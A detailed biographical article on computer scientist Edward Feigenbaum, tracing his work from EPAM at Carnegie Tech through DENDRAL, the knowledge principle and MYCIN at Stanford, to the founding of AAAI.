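# Edward Feigenbaum: his career from Carnegie Tech to Stanford and expert systems

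## Carnegie Tech and Berkeley, 1952–1964: a model of human memory and the first AI anthology

Edward Feigenbaum (born 1936) is an American computer scientist best known for expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human specialists. He is often called the "father of expert systems", and in 1994 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. His career follows one of the main arguments of the first decades of artificial intelligence (AI), over whether a program's ability comes from a good general method of reasoning or from knowing a great deal about its subject. He trained with the pioneers of general methods but became the leading advocate of knowledge. Most of the detail about his early years comes from Feigenbaum himself, chiefly from interviews he gave at 71 to Donald Knuth, in the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum*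 (2007), and to Nils Nilsson, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). His notes on his old papers, in Stanford University's *Direct links to the Edward A. Feigenbaum documents*, correct the interviews on several points.

### Symbols, search and lists

In 1956 Feigenbaum learned what people now call symbolic AI. A symbolic program represents things with symbols (a letter, a word, a proposition P) and reasons by comparing and rearranging them under explicit rules. Nothing in it corresponds to a brain cell. Feigenbaum insisted to both interviewers that he and his teachers modelled minds rather than brains, and that they disliked the popular phrase "giant brains". He compared their theories to the gas law, which relates pressure to volume and temperature without describing each molecule.

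Most interesting problems have far too many possible solutions for a program to try them all. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to discard or postpone unpromising possibilities, but it isn't guaranteed to find the answer. Feigenbaum's teacher Herbert Simon, in *Artificial intelligence* (1995), contrasted it with "brute force disciplined by mathematics", calculation that exploits the regular structure of a problem and always reaches the answer. He argued that by giving up this guarantee, people can sometimes use very little computation to solve problems that are hard even for large computers.

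A program that reasons in this way needs data that can change shape while it runs, which the numerical languages of the 1950s handled badly. List processing lets a program work with symbols and lists of symbols, not only numbers. Each list has a name that is itself a symbol, so a list can contain other lists to any depth, and the program can extend them as it runs. An object can also have a "description list" of attributes and values, such as colour (red) and size (large).

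### Carnegie Tech

Feigenbaum entered the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) in Pittsburgh in September 1952, at age 16, with a scholarship worth $680 a year. He had found the school through an advertisement; the adviser at his New Jersey high school never mentioned MIT. He chose electrical engineering because his parents knew that engineers found jobs. The course mostly covered generating and transmitting power, with electronics only in the final year.

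After earning top marks in his first year, Feigenbaum felt that a university should offer more. His adviser let him take a course called "Ideas and Social Change" in the Graduate School of Industrial Administration, a new business school that emphasized mathematics more than most. The instructor, James March, began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, which is difficult for a second-year engineering student. March then hired him for a summer of experiments on how small groups reach decisions, which the experimenters watched through one-way glass. March was writing *Organizations* with Herbert Simon in the room next door.

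Simon was a behavioural scientist who would later win the Nobel prize in economics. He had argued that people search until they find a choice that is good enough, rather than calculating the best possible one, and he called this satisficing. In 1955–56 Feigenbaum, now in his final year, joined Simon's six-student seminar on mathematical models in the social sciences. Feigenbaum recalled in a Computer History Museum interview with Knuth that, at the first meeting after the holidays in January 1956, Simon told the class, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." Newell had moved to Pittsburgh the previous autumn from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded largely by the Air Force. When the students asked what Simon meant by a machine, he handed out the manual of the IBM 701, an early scientific computer. Feigenbaum, who had never seen a computer,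 read the manual through the night and by morning had decided to stay with Simon instead of taking an engineering job.

The thinking machine was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in elementary logic. Newell and Simon took the theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, where the symbols P and Q stand for any statement, so the program needed no knowledge of the world. It started from the theorem and worked back towards the axioms. The number of possible paths grew quickly, and the program used heuristics to rule some out. For example, if a path led to a formula with a lot of "nots", the program dropped it and tried another.

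In January 1956 the Logic Theorist had not yet run on a computer. In his autobiography, Simon dates the breakthrough to 15 December 1955, but he and Newell then had only a program on paper, which students and faculty acted out in a classroom, raising their hands when a decision came up. Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, got a version running over the following months, and the document archive Bitsavers lists RAND's paper on it under July 1956. The logician Hao Wang objected that a known procedure could prove the same theorems in seconds. Newell and Simon's side replied that they knew this, but wanted to find out how a problem-solver might prove them without such a procedure. Feigenbaum had no part in the Logic Theorist, and he heard about the Dartmouth conference of summer 1956, usually taken as the start of AI as a field, only when Newell and Simon came back from it.

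He spent that summer at IBM in New York, partly for the money. IBM taught him to program the 650, which Carnegie was about to get, and the larger 704. John Backus also told the students about Fortran, which would let them write formulas instead of machine codes. When Feigenbaum returned in September as a doctoral student, the 650 was in the basement of the business school because the mathematics and physics departments had not wanted it. Very few people on campus could program it, so he often had it to himself.

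One early use was a term paper in which Feigenbaum, March and the economist Richard Cyert simulated the American Can Company and the Continental Can Company competing on price and quantity, then compared the results with what the firms had actually done. The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper because simulation did not count as economics in 1958. Feigenbaum presented it at the American Economic Association's meeting that December, and *Behavioral Science* published it in 1959. The three believed theirs was the first simulation of its kind until they learned that Austin Hoggatt had done one earlier.

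His other programming job was IPL, the Information Processing Language, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had devised for the Logic Theorist. IPL-I existed only on paper. Shaw put IPL-II on RAND's own computer, the Johnniac. IPL-III forced the programmer to do everything through nested routines, which was beautiful but nearly unusable, and Newell and Shaw soon backed away from it. There was only one Johnniac, and Newell wanted a version for machines that other laboratories had. He asked Feigenbaum, who was spending his summers at RAND, to program it. The design was chiefly Newell and Shaw's. The team wrote the manual first, to keep the specification from changing, and Feigenbaum then wrote most of the code for the IBM 709 and 7090. In the Nilsson interview he calls this public version IPL-IV, but the 1961 manual and his own note in the Stanford University listing show that it was IPL-V. He also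 told Knuth that IPL-V's description lists were object-oriented programming, years before the term existed. This is partly right, since a symbol on such a list could stand for a program as well as a value, but it is overstated, because IPL had no classes from which objects inherit their behaviour.

### EPAM

Simon did not believe in graduate courses. He thought a doctorate was an apprenticeship in research and should take three years. When Feigenbaum reported to Simon's office in September 1956, Simon opened *Scientific American* to an article on how people memorise lists and told him to make sense of the data.

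Since Hermann Ebbinghaus in the nineteenth century, psychologists had collected a great deal of data on how people memorise nonsense syllables. Each syllable was a consonant, a vowel and a consonant, such as DAX or JIR, chosen to study learning without meaning. In serial learning, the subject goes through a list in a fixed order until every item is right. In paired-associate learning, the subject sees one syllable and has to answer with its partner, and the experimenter shuffles the pairs between rounds. The results were among the most repeatable in psychology, and Simon wanted a few simple assumptions that would reproduce the numbers.

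The outcome was EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer. In the preface to his thesis, *An Information Processing Theory of Verbal Learning* (1959), Feigenbaum credited both Newell and Simon with the original idea, though he later said he knew of no other mention of Newell's part in it. Feigenbaum devised most of the working mechanism and the experiments with it himself, and Simon went over them on Saturday mornings.

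EPAM I, the first version, dealt with one result, the serial position curve, in which people make the fewest errors at the ends of a list and the most towards the middle. Feigenbaum and Simon (1961), in *A Theory of the Serial Position Effect*, explained it with a learner who has a very small immediate memory, masters one item every *k* seconds on average, and treats the ends of the list as anchor points, working inwards from them. If one pass through the list lasts *T* seconds, the learner masters the *r*-th item learned after about *rk* seconds, or *rk*/*T* passes, and gets it wrong until then. The middle items are learned last, so most errors occur there. With 12 syllables at two seconds each and a *k* of 30, the first item learned takes a little over one pass and the last takes 15. On a list of *n* items, the *r*-th item learned accounts for 2*r*/(*n*(*n*+1)) of all errors, which in this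 example runs from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent. This share does not depend on *k*, so on this reckoning a slow learner and a fast one should produce curves of the same shape.

EPAM II, the version in Feigenbaum's thesis, modeled how a person learns a single syllable, which EPAM I did not. Feigenbaum drew on experiments showing that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices. The number of questions in a tree of yes-or-no questions grows the same way, since doubling the number of items adds only one question. He called his tree a discrimination net. It starts empty, and the program adds a test only when it needs one to tell two items apart.

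The tests concern the shapes of letters. Say DAX arrives first. The net has nothing in it, so the program stores an image of DAX and asks no questions. Then JIR arrives, ends up at the same spot and fails to match. The program looks for a difference, and because people attend to the ends of a syllable before the middle, it looks at the first letter. D has a closed loop and J has none. One test is enough, and the program puts DAX on one branch and JIR on the other. Now add DEP. Its first letter has a loop, so the test sends it to DAX, where again it fails to match. The first letters are identical, so the program turns to the last ones: P has a loop and X does not. The net has grown to this:

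```
Does the first letter have a closed loop?
   no  -> JIR
   yes -> Does the last letter have a closed loop?
             no  -> DAX
             yes -> DEP
```

No test has touched a vowel, and none will until two syllables turn up that agree at both ends.

To recognise DAX among these three syllables, the program needs two answers about loops. It would mistake DUX for DAX, but this causes no errors when only these three syllables are on the list. To recall DAX, by saying or printing it, the program needs all three letters, so it stores a full image at the end of the branch. Psychologists already knew that recognition is easier than recall. In EPAM, recall is harder because the program has to store more for it. Building the full image is also the slow part of learning. Feigenbaum and Simon reviewed many published experiments and worked out that a subject needs roughly 30 seconds of study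 per syllable, however the experimenter divides the time, so shorter exposures require more rounds.

Feigenbaum was most pleased by a result he had not built in. During a simulated experiment on the 650, the program learned a response, lost it on the next round, got it back, and lost it again. He suspected a bug, but the cause was that the program stored only as much detail as it needed at the time. When it learns to answer DAX with JIR, for example, it stores with DAX the cue "first letter, no loop", which is just enough to find JIR in the net. When KOV is added later, its first letter also has no loop, so the program adds a test on the last letter to separate the two. The old cue doesn't include the last letter, so it no longer leads reliably to JIR, although the image of JIR is intact. Adding one more detail to the cue restores the answer until another new syllable disrupts it. Human subjects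 show the same pattern, which psychologists call interference. Feigenbaum added "A Triumph!" to his note that the amount of forgetting was in line with the published evidence.

Feigenbaum and Simon reported that their theory predicts both the general shape of the serial curve and its numbers, which is impressive for so few assumptions. But they had seen the curve when they chose the assumptions, and the 30 seconds is an average taken from the data. The model's forgetting is stronger evidence, because nobody built it in. EPAM mostly lacked experiments by people who had set out to test it, and Feigenbaum did not want to do those himself. In 1965 Simon wrote to him that experiments the psychologist Arthur Jensen had offered in support of his own theory also confirmed EPAM, and that EPAM had come first. In 2007 Feigenbaum told Knuth that EPAM was still the best theory of verbal learning in psychology,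 though neither he nor Simon was much of a neutral judge. Until his death in 2001, Simon continued to develop EPAM with Howard Richman, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it influenced CHREST, a later model of how chess players remember positions.

Feigenbaum and Simon's *A theory of the serial position effect* (1962) appeared in the *British Journal of Psychology* after a delay and much conflict between Simon and the editor. Feigenbaum misremembered the journal as *Psychological Review*.

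Feigenbaum also believes that EPAM was the first program to grow trees in this way, but the dates do not quite support him. EPAM I had no net, so the claim cannot go back to the start of the project in 1956. The thesis gives a firm date for the net, August 1959, and History of Information's *Edward Feigenbaum Programs One of the First Computer Models of How People* suggests that his first publication on EPAM was a conference paper of May 1961. By then, René de la Briandais had described a branching file for looking up words letter by letter, at a conference in March 1959, and Edward Fredkin had published his "trie memory" in 1960. Feigenbaum's net must have been running for some time before he wrote it up, so he may have been first in practice, but the publications do not establish this. He explained that he and Simon were behaving like psychologists, and it did not occur to them that the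 tree was worth a paper of its own.

### A year in England

Feigenbaum defended the thesis on a September morning in 1959, flew to New York, and boarded the liner *United States* the same afternoon. Carnegie awarded degrees only in June, so his doctorate is dated 1960.

He was going to the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, near London, on a Fulbright fellowship. Alan Turing had once worked there, and the laboratory had held a large conference on the mechanisation of thought in 1958, which led Feigenbaum to conclude that it was active in AI. It wasn't particularly active, and he found the place dull and the equipment primitive; people were still punching cards one hole at a time. The best part of the year was in Cambridge, where he got to know Roger Needham and Karen Spärck Jones, both later eminent computer scientists, who wanted to hear about list processing. Simon had offered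 him a postdoctoral post, for two years as he remembered it. He later thought he should have taken it and skipped England, because he still had a lot to learn from Simon about how to do science.

### Berkeley

He already had a job to come back to, at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to live near San Francisco, and Simon had first tried to place him in Stanford's psychology department, which said no. The Berkeley school was keen to imitate Carnegie and hired both Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, another of Simon's students. Feigenbaum arrived in September 1960 as an assistant professor, with a salary of $7,600 for nine months.

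The two taught organisation theory and a course on AI and the simulation of thinking, which was open to anyone at Berkeley who was interested. Such courses were so rare that *Behavioral Science* printed an account of this one in 1962, with short papers by the students. Their first research money came from the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, on Simon's recommendation. Then J. C. R. Licklider, who had started an office for computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), came looking for people to fund. Feigenbaum worked out that ARPA's money began in late 1963 or early 1964 from a draft paper that mentions the support. Under the contract, Feigenbaum worked on AI, which at this stage meant finishing EPAM III with Simon by long distance, and the electrical engineer Harry Huskey was to build a medium-sized time-sharing system, which lets many people use a computer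 at once. David Evans took over when Huskey left for a sabbatical in India, and the resulting machine was sold as the SDS 940. Feigenbaum sat in on the meetings and said that he learned computer engineering from Evans in a year. Some lists of Feigenbaum's doctoral students include Niklaus Wirth, who later designed the language Pascal, but Huskey was Wirth's main adviser and Feigenbaum was the second reader.

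The course had no textbook. The papers were scattered across the journals and proceedings of several disciplines, and Feigenbaum and Feldman had to leave copies in the library for students. So they collected about twenty of them in a book, *Computers and Thought*, with an introduction by Feigenbaum and linking passages that he thought were mainly Feldman's. Feigenbaum said their secretary, Pamela McCorduck, really did the work. She was an undergraduate who later became a writer and his co-author. Feigenbaum and Feldman offered the book to Prentice-Hall, where the series editor, Herbert Simon, advised against it because he thought it would not sell. McGraw-Hill published it in 1963, and it sold well. Simon later called his advice one of the big mistakes of his career.

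Because the field had hardly any books, the anthology's selection of papers did much to define it. Simon later identified three aims among the papers: to write programs that show intelligence by any means, programs that solve problems the way people do, and programs that do useful work, such as Fred Tonge's for balancing an assembly line. EPAM belonged to the second group, while the expert systems Feigenbaum became known for belong to the third.

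The royalties would have come to very little for each contributor and went instead to the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young researchers that the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence has presented since the early 1970s. Terry Winograd and Douglas Lenat were among the early winners. In both interviews, Feigenbaum said that he and Feldman had the idea and proposed it to the contributors. But in his correspondence from 1964–66, George Forsythe, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, asks Newell to act as a committee of one and suggest what to do with the money. In a note on the letters, Feigenbaum admits that he had completely forgotten this when he gave talks about the prize. It is not clear who thought of it first.

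Despite all this activity, Feigenbaum told Nilsson that he found his research at Berkeley very frustrating. This was partly because he worked in the business school, and few of the doctoral students interested in computers came there; they applied to electrical engineering or mathematics instead. The school was also unsure how to judge someone who published in psychology and computing journals, and it took months to decide on his tenure. He also belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human Learning, where he had hoped to find interest in EPAM, but as he saw it, the psychologists there preferred to repeat the same experiment with different settings.

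Feigenbaum no longer wanted to do psychology. While working on his thesis, he had shared Newell and Simon's ambition to match a program to human data line by line. He now wanted a really smart machine, and he did not think that nonsense syllables or puzzles would lead to one. At the end of the introduction to *Computers and Thought*, he had guessed that the way forward was induction, which meant taking in data, building a model of the world from it, and testing and revising the model. He considered and rejected several problems on which to pursue this idea, and was still looking for one in 1964, the year before he moved to Stanford.

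## Stanford from 1965: DENDRAL and the laboratories that grew from it

Feigenbaum told Nilsson in the Computer History Museum interview that he really wanted the "ultra intelligent computer". He took the idea from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He remembered two versions of Good's paper, one from 1956 and one perhaps from the early 1960s. These dates look wrong. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" appeared in 1965 and grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Good had already imagined machines designing better machines in a 1959 IBM report. Feigenbaum may well have heard of the talks, but he could not have read the 1965 paper before he chose his direction.

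Feigenbaum wanted to study induction and needed somewhere to test it. He thought of himself as more a discoverer than an inventor, and he had to watch a program struggle with real problems before he learned anything. People who wrote chess programs had studied chess books or were strong players themselves, so he looked for the experts in induction. He chose scientists, since their job is to turn data into hypotheses.

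He was saying this at Saturday meetings on computer models of thought, which the psychologist Karl Pribram ran near Stanford and Joshua Lederberg attended. Lederberg had won a Nobel prize for his work on the genetics of bacteria, had learned to program in a summer course in 1962, and was running a laboratory for NASA that designed instruments to look for life on Mars. His *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* dates their first meeting to 6 April 1963. Lederberg was already looking for a way to represent molecules in a computer. The two kept in touch but settled on a joint problem only after Feigenbaum had moved to Stanford, as Feigenbaum confirmed in a 1984 message that Lederberg reprints.

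Feigenbaum decided to leave Berkeley partly because the university hesitated over giving him tenure. The review had come early, in 1963–64, because the business school had started him above the usual salary. He told John McCarthy, who had named the field of AI and had come to Stanford in 1962, that he was looking for another job. McCarthy recommended him to George Forsythe, the founder of Stanford's computer science department, who agreed at once. Feigenbaum spent the autumn of 1964 in Russia as a guest of the Academy of Sciences, returned to Berkeley during the Free Speech Movement, left on 31 December and started at Stanford on 1 January 1965. Bert Raphael, whom he had just hired to build up AI at Berkeley, had almost nobody to work with there and soon moved to the Stanford Research Institute.

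### How DENDRAL worked

Lederberg suggested working out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample, breaks its molecules into fragments and sorts the charged ones by mass. The spectrum lists the masses and how abundant each was. The chemist usually also knows the molecule's formula, which gives the number of each kind of atom but not how the atoms are joined. Molecules with the same formula but different structures are called isomers. Ethanol and methyl ether, for instance, are both C2H6O. A probe on Mars might find compounds that no library on Earth listed, so looking up the spectrum would not be enough.

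DENDRAL, short for "dendritic algorithm", began as Lederberg's procedure for listing every isomer of a formula. The only chemistry it uses is valence, the number of bonds each atom forms (four for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen). The procedure chooses a centre for the molecule, which may be an atom or a bond, and divides the remaining atoms into groups in every possible way. It applies the same method to each group to build every possible branch, then attaches the branches to the centre. A fixed ordering of structures ensures that each one appears exactly once. At first the procedure covered only molecules without rings. Feigenbaum immediately recognised it as the equivalent of the part of a chess program that lists all the legal moves without evaluating them.

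For all but the smallest molecules the list is far too long, so DENDRAL used heuristic search. *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, a 1969 paper by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes a program that first checks the spectrum for patterns chemists associate with particular groups of atoms. It puts the groups it finds on a list called GOODLIST, and every structure must contain them. Another list, BADLIST, holds groups that the spectrum excludes and arrangements too unstable to exist, such as two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. The generator checks BADLIST whenever it adds an atom. If it drops a half-built molecule, it also avoids building everything that would have grown from it. A second program, the Predictor, then roughly simulates the mass spectrometer to calculate the spectrum each surviving structure should give. The last step ranks the candidates by comparing these spectra with the measured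 one.

A small case, simpler than those the team published, shows how the parts fit together. The formula C5H10O has a mass of 5 × 12 + 10 + 16 = 86. Suppose that the compound is a ketone, which has a carbonyl group (CO, mass 28) between two carbon atoms. There are three possibilities:

| Ketone | Structure | Fragments from breaks beside CO | Peak at 58 predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-pentanone | CH3–CO–CH2–CH2–CH3 | 43 and 71 | yes |
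| 3-methyl-2-butanone | CH3–CO–CH(CH3)2 | 43 and 71 | no |
| 3-pentanone | CH3–CH2–CO–CH2–CH3 | 57 and 57 | no |

Ketones tend to break beside the carbonyl group, on one side in some molecules and on the other side in others, and the CO stays with the charged fragment. Both kinds of charged fragment therefore include the CO, so their masses add up to 86 + 28 = 114. Buchanan and colleagues give the rule as *x*1 + *x*2 = *M* + 28, where *M* is the mass of the molecule. At least one of the two fragments' peaks must be high, and there should also be high peaks 28 units below each, from fragments that have gone on to lose their CO. If the spectrum has peaks at 43 and 71, the CO has one carbon on one side and three on the other. This eliminates 3-pentanone before the generator builds it. The other two ketones remain, because three carbons weigh the same in a straight chain as in a branched one.

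The Predictor can distinguish 2-pentanone from 3-methyl-2-butanone. In 2-pentanone, the chain is long enough to bend round and pass a hydrogen atom to the oxygen. The molecule then loses a piece of mass 28, leaving a fragment of mass 58, in a process called the McLafferty rearrangement. The chain in 3-methyl-2-butanone is one carbon too short for this, so a clear peak at 58 points to 2-pentanone.

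The 1969 program also had a special rule for ketones with a CH3 next to the CO, but the rule would fail for 2-pentanone, which is one of them. It requires a high peak at 43 and a low one at *M* − 43. For 2-pentanone, *M* is 86 and these are the same peak, so the rule only makes sense for larger molecules.

### Results and credit

The worked example in the 1969 paper is 3-octanone, C8H16O. Valence alone allows 790 structures without rings, of which 698 are chemically stable. Once the program had inferred from the spectrum that the molecule was an ethyl ketone, the generator produced three structures, including the right one. *Applications of artificial intelligence for chemical inference. II* (Sutherland, Lederberg and colleagues, 1969), which is catalogued with seven authors, presented the work on ketones to chemists. By 1970 the program could also handle rings, and Feigenbaum and Lederberg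 (1970) and their chemist colleagues described how to identify each of 27 possible ketones of formula C6H10O by combining the mass spectrum with two other kinds of measurement. A later interactive version, CONGEN, let chemists enter what they knew about a compound. In one demonstration, ten facts about a compound of formula C12H14O narrowed the possibilities to 47 structures.

These figures show how far the program could narrow a search, not how often it was right. Its heuristic rules could throw out the correct answer. When that happened, the chemists studied the output and the team changed the program, so it was partly tuned on its own test cases. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective that Feigenbaum and Lederberg co-wrote, admits that nobody ran any single version on all of the problems. It also reports that chemists outside the project used the programs in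 their own research, and that one version correctly identified the compounds in unseparated mixtures of estrogens, which took too much cross-checking to do thoroughly by hand.

Others wrote most of DENDRAL. Lederberg devised the generating algorithm, and William White programmed a first prototype in 1965. Georgia Sutherland turned the algorithm into a full program in Lisp, the list-processing language that McCarthy had invented. *DENDRAL* (Sutherland, 1967) describes a version that already filtered out impossible structures and kept a record of its earlier work. Sutherland and White were master's students. Feigenbaum and Richard Watson had circulated a description of the project to attract doctoral students, but none came. Feigenbaum later thought this was lucky, because Sutherland and White cared more about getting the program to run than about pursuing their own ideas. Harold Brown, Larry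 Masinter and Larry Hjelmeland solved the mathematics of chemical rings.

Bruce Buchanan was writing a philosophy thesis at Michigan State on the logic of scientific discovery when he applied to RAND for a summer job in 1964, and RAND passed his letter on to Feigenbaum. A year later he wanted a reference for posts in philosophy, and Feigenbaum talked him into joining DENDRAL instead. Buchanan did much of the work of collecting the chemists' knowledge. He also moved the rules of mass spectrometry from the Lisp procedures, where Sutherland and others had first written them, into a separate table that people could read and edit without changing the rest of the program. Lederberg called this redesign a paradigm shift, and it became the standard layout for expert systems. Most of the chemistry came from Carl Djerassi, a leading mass spectrometrist better known for his part in developing the contraceptive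 pill, and from Alan Duffield in his laboratory.

Feigenbaum saw Lederberg's algorithm as the basis for a heuristic search, recruited and ran the group, helped raise its money, and worked out what the project meant for AI. His memory for details is less reliable. He told Nilsson that he thought DENDRAL had not run on the Q-32, a former air-defence computer in Santa Monica that ARPA had opened to researchers over telephone lines. But Lederberg remembered using it, and Lindsay and colleagues recall telephone bills of $2,000 a month.

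### The knowledge principle

In the spring of 1968 Feigenbaum had to write a paper for a workshop in Edinburgh, so he reviewed DENDRAL's experiments since 1966 to work out what the project had achieved. The search method had hardly changed, but the answers had kept improving as the team added more knowledge of chemistry. He summed this up in a phrase adapted from Francis Bacon, "in the knowledge lies the power", and in 2007 he called it the one huge insight of his career.

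He recalled this as the message of the Edinburgh paper, *Heuristic DENDRAL* (1969). The paper's stated purpose is only to describe the program as it stood and sketch some plans. Lederberg dates the full argument to a 1971 paper. He also remembered pressing Feigenbaum about how little DENDRAL had to do with general intelligence, and Feigenbaum answering that this was exactly the point, because the program worked through knowledge and not tricks.

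Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat gave the knowledge principle its formal wording in 1987. Under this principle, a system performs at a high level primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use, which includes the concepts, facts, methods, models and heuristics of its field. Lindsay and colleagues add that with such knowledge, even a simple method of inference is enough. The principle broke with the approach of Feigenbaum's teachers, Newell and Simon. Their General Problem Solver, the most admired program of the early 1960s, kept its knowledge of a subject in a small table, which Feigenbaum estimated at perhaps two dozen facts.

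The 3-octanone example is good evidence for the principle, since a few rules about peaks eliminated all but three of 698 structures. But the rules could do this only because Lederberg's generator had set out the possible structures so clearly, and few subjects have a comparable generator. Feigenbaum's series of experiments also varied the knowledge while leaving the search largely unchanged, so it could not show what a better search would have achieved. Lindsay and colleagues concede that DENDRAL's success, at a time when general systems were failing, does not settle which approach is better.

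A stronger test came when Larry Roberts of ARPA asked whether the same approach would identify Soviet submarines from underwater microphones. The ocean was full of noise, and there was no way to list every possible answer. Feigenbaum tried the DENDRAL method first and it failed. The group then adapted the "blackboard" from Hearsay, a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon. A blackboard holds hypotheses at several levels, and a clue at any level can support or weaken a hypothesis at another. Here the levels ran from lines in the sound spectrum up to machinery, single submarines and the whole fleet. If a submarine fell silent, the program lowered its confidence gradually and gave up only after about an hour, because it had a rule that Soviet crews liked to hide behind undersea mountains. Feigenbaum said it was the hardest problem he had ever faced and that he could hardly believe they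 had solved it. If they did, the reliance on knowledge carried over to a quite different method of search, as the principle would predict. But the work was classified and done off campus, with Penny Nii as chief engineer, and Feigenbaum gave Nilsson no scores.

### Getting the knowledge

If knowledge is what matters, somebody has to collect it, and Feigenbaum called this work knowledge engineering. Djerassi's recruitment set the pattern. The team deliberately showed him poor results, and when he called them really stupid, they asked, as planned, what he knew about mass spectrometry that the program didn't. The question drew him in, and he laid out a series of compound families for the team to work through.

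Duffield then met Buchanan almost every day. The program ran at McCarthy's AI laboratory in the hills, a 20-minute drive from the chemistry department, which was one reason Feigenbaum moved the work to a computer on campus. Buchanan and colleagues also wrote a routine that prompted a chemist at the keyboard for information about a new group of atoms and added the answers to the program's tables. Feigenbaum thought an interviewer could always draw out an expert's knowledge by going through specific cases. He did not accept that some expertise is tacit, meaning that the expert can never put it into words.

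Extracting the experts' knowledge was slow, however. Lederberg called it "unbelievably arduous" and estimated that 90 per cent of the effort went into debugging and validation. Each weekly meeting produced a dozen new ideas, and each idea took weeks to program before anyone could tell whether it was any good. The experts also had to give up time from their own research. By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the whole field.

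To get round it, he had a program learn the rules for itself. *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, presents the first steps towards Meta-DENDRAL, which took molecules of known structure together with their spectra and looked for rules that connected the two. Like DENDRAL, it generated every candidate of the right form, in this case rules, and then discarded those that the data contradicted. This was also the closest Feigenbaum came to his original goal of induction. The program found new rules for one narrow family of steroids, the ketoandrostanes, and the team published them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. Feigenbaum remembered that the program got credit only in a footnote, but its name is in the paper's title. Tom Mitchell, a student on the project, developed the idea into a more general method of learning. Feigenbaum expected others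 to follow, but machine learning researchers turned to statistics, which he called a tremendous disappointment.

### The Heuristic Programming Project and its successors

Feigenbaum liked to say that one success proved little, so the group looked for other subjects. It became the Heuristic Programming Project. Its numbered papers start in 1967, according to a December 1979 list preserved by SAILDART (1979), an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's files. Around 1984 the project became part of a larger Knowledge Systems Laboratory, and the numbers on its reports changed from HPP to KSL. The project's other programs of the 1970s included CRYSALIS, which used blackboards to work out the shapes of proteins from X-ray data, and MOLGEN, which planned experiments in genetic engineering. For years Feigenbaum had teased Lederberg for recommending every field except his own, genetics. Lederberg agreed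 to genetics only after gene splicing was invented in the early 1970s, when there was so little to know about the new techniques that a program could start level with the experts.

DENDRAL ran on ACME, a shared computer that Lederberg and Feigenbaum had set up for Stanford's medical school, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*. When ACME's grant was running out, they persuaded the National Institutes of Health to pay for SUMEX-AIM, a machine devoted to AI in medicine and biology. Its funding began at the end of 1973. Researchers across the country could use it through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and within a few years its programs for analysing genetic sequences had hundreds of users. Lederberg ran SUMEX-AIM until he left Stanford in 1978, and Feigenbaum took over.

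The best known of the medical programs was MYCIN, which advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote it for a doctorate in the mid-1970s. Buchanan guided the design, and much of the medical knowledge came from Stanley Cohen, a professor of pharmacology who became famous as one of the inventors of gene splicing. Feigenbaum led the laboratory and the search for medical problems that had brought Cohen in. MYCIN held several hundred if–then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and it worked backwards from a possible diagnosis to the questions it needed to ask. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported a test in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each of ten meningitis cases they collected ten treatment plans: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford specialists,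 a research fellow, a resident and a student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside experts judged the plans without knowing where they came from. They accepted MYCIN's in 52 of 80 judgements, or 65 per cent, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two judgements, and ten cases is a small sample, but it was clearly performing at the level of the specialists. It never went into routine use. Allen Newell called it the "granddaddy of expert systems", and Lindsay and colleagues accept that DENDRAL's claim to have been the first expert system is debatable.

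Feigenbaum also took on two large administrative jobs at Stanford, and he regretted the research time he lost to both. He directed the Computation Center, which had a budget of $2 million to $2.5 million a year, from the summer of 1965, when he was 29, until about the end of 1968. IBM had promised the center a time-sharing system for the new 360/67 computer. One of Feigenbaum's students simulated the system and showed that it would not work, but IBM refused to believe a simulation, and Stanford had to switch to another machine. In 1976 he became chair of the computer science department. He set out to cut the average time for a doctorate from five and a half years to four, having finished his own in three, but the average had not changed when he resigned in 1981, a year early.

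## Companies, the book on Japan and the Air Force, 1979–1997

In 1979 AI researchers in the United States had an international conference every two years but no society of their own. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon recalls in *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)* (2005) that he had helped run the last two conferences and wanted a permanent office to preserve knowledge of how things were done. That August, at the conference in Tokyo, he and a mostly American group of organisers decided to start a society. Allen Newell became its first president and Feigenbaum the president-elect.

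The founders debated the name for many months. Newell admitted that outsiders, including some computer scientists, took "artificial intelligence" as a sign that the work was not real science, but he told the members to cherish the name anyway. Feigenbaum had left the term out of his own laboratory's name. He told Knuth in the Computer History Museum interview that he did so partly because McCarthy's laboratory already used it, and partly because it was "like touching a nerve", since people were writing books against AI and some ARPA directors thought it crazy to work on. He picked "heuristic programming" because linear programming and dynamic programming were respectable subjects.

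AAAI lists Feigenbaum as its president for 1980–81, but he gives his term as 1981–82 in *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, where he is commenting on the agenda of a council meeting on 24 August 1981. AAAI's dates are more likely, since Newell took office in 1979 and presidents served one-year terms at the time. The agenda may come from the end of Feigenbaum's term.

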